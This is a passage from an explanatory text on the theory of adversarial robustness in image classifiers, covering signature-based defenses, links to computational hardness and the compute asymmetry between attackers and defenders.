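The task is very artificial. All the protection comes from the signatures, and h is as fragile as before. The first classifier also rejects harmless changes, such as compressing an image, because any change to x invalidates the signature. A camera that signed its photographs would not protect against a sticker on a road sign, since it would sign the picture with the sticker in it. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their example could be called ad hoc, but reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robustness at all. They leave open whether it helps with natural problems such as image classification.

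They also proved a converse. Suppose an efficient learner produces classifiers that unlimited attackers fool noticeably more often than efficient attackers do, on data that we can sample efficiently. Then NP is hard on average. To prove this, they train a classifier, draw a test input, and write the statement "this input has an adversarial example within the budget" as a logical formula. Because unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often, a noticeable share of these formulas have solutions that efficient algorithms can't find. Combining many of them gives formulas that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm solves with more than negligible probability.

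So, as far as anyone knows, arguing that hardness protects trained networks from all efficient attackers, in this asymptotic sense, requires assuming more than P ≠ NP. In some settings, hardness provides no protection. Garg and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them, Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody, showing that when an input's coordinates are statistically independent, a polynomial-time attacker can find adversarial examples by changing only a small fraction of the coordinates. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so this result doesn't cover images.

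Theory also allows classifiers with weaknesses that only the holder of a secret can find, as *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) recounts.

### How much more the attacker can spend

The defender has to run the attack at every training step. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 200 passes through them require ten million attacks. With 7 PGD steps each, that is 70 million gradient computations. An attacker with the same amount of compute could use all of it on a single image. The defender can't match this by using a stronger attack in training. Kaulen set a limit of 1,000 seconds for certifying each test image. Ten million runs of an exact solver at 1,000 seconds each would take one machine about 317 years.

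Marro and Lombardi list further advantages for the attacker, who can study the finished network before choosing a method and can concentrate on one input, whereas the defender has to protect a large part of the input space without losing much accuracy. An attacker who can choose the image can also try many and keep the most vulnerable one. The attacker also doesn't need the highest loss, because any perturbation that changes the network's answer is enough.

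Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, compare the two sides by explicit budgets instead of asking only whether a task takes polynomial time. They measure a budget by the size of the circuit that each side can use. For every classification task that a small enough circuit can learn, and every budget S, they prove that at least one of the following exists:

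- an attack of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S
- a defense of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S

If S is 10²⁰, for example, the weaker side has less than 10¹⁰. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two exists for a given task. Its rules also differ from those of adversarial training, because the attacker may submit any input, however far from a natural one, and the defender may flag inputs as suspicious.

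More computation doesn't always produce a much better attack. If the time needed for an exact search doubles with every unstable neuron, ten million times the computation lets the search handle only 23 more unstable neurons. Extra restarts of PGD can help even less. On the 200-cycle network, going from 100,000 restarts to ten million typically raises the best output only from about 590 to about 600, still far below the maximum of 800.
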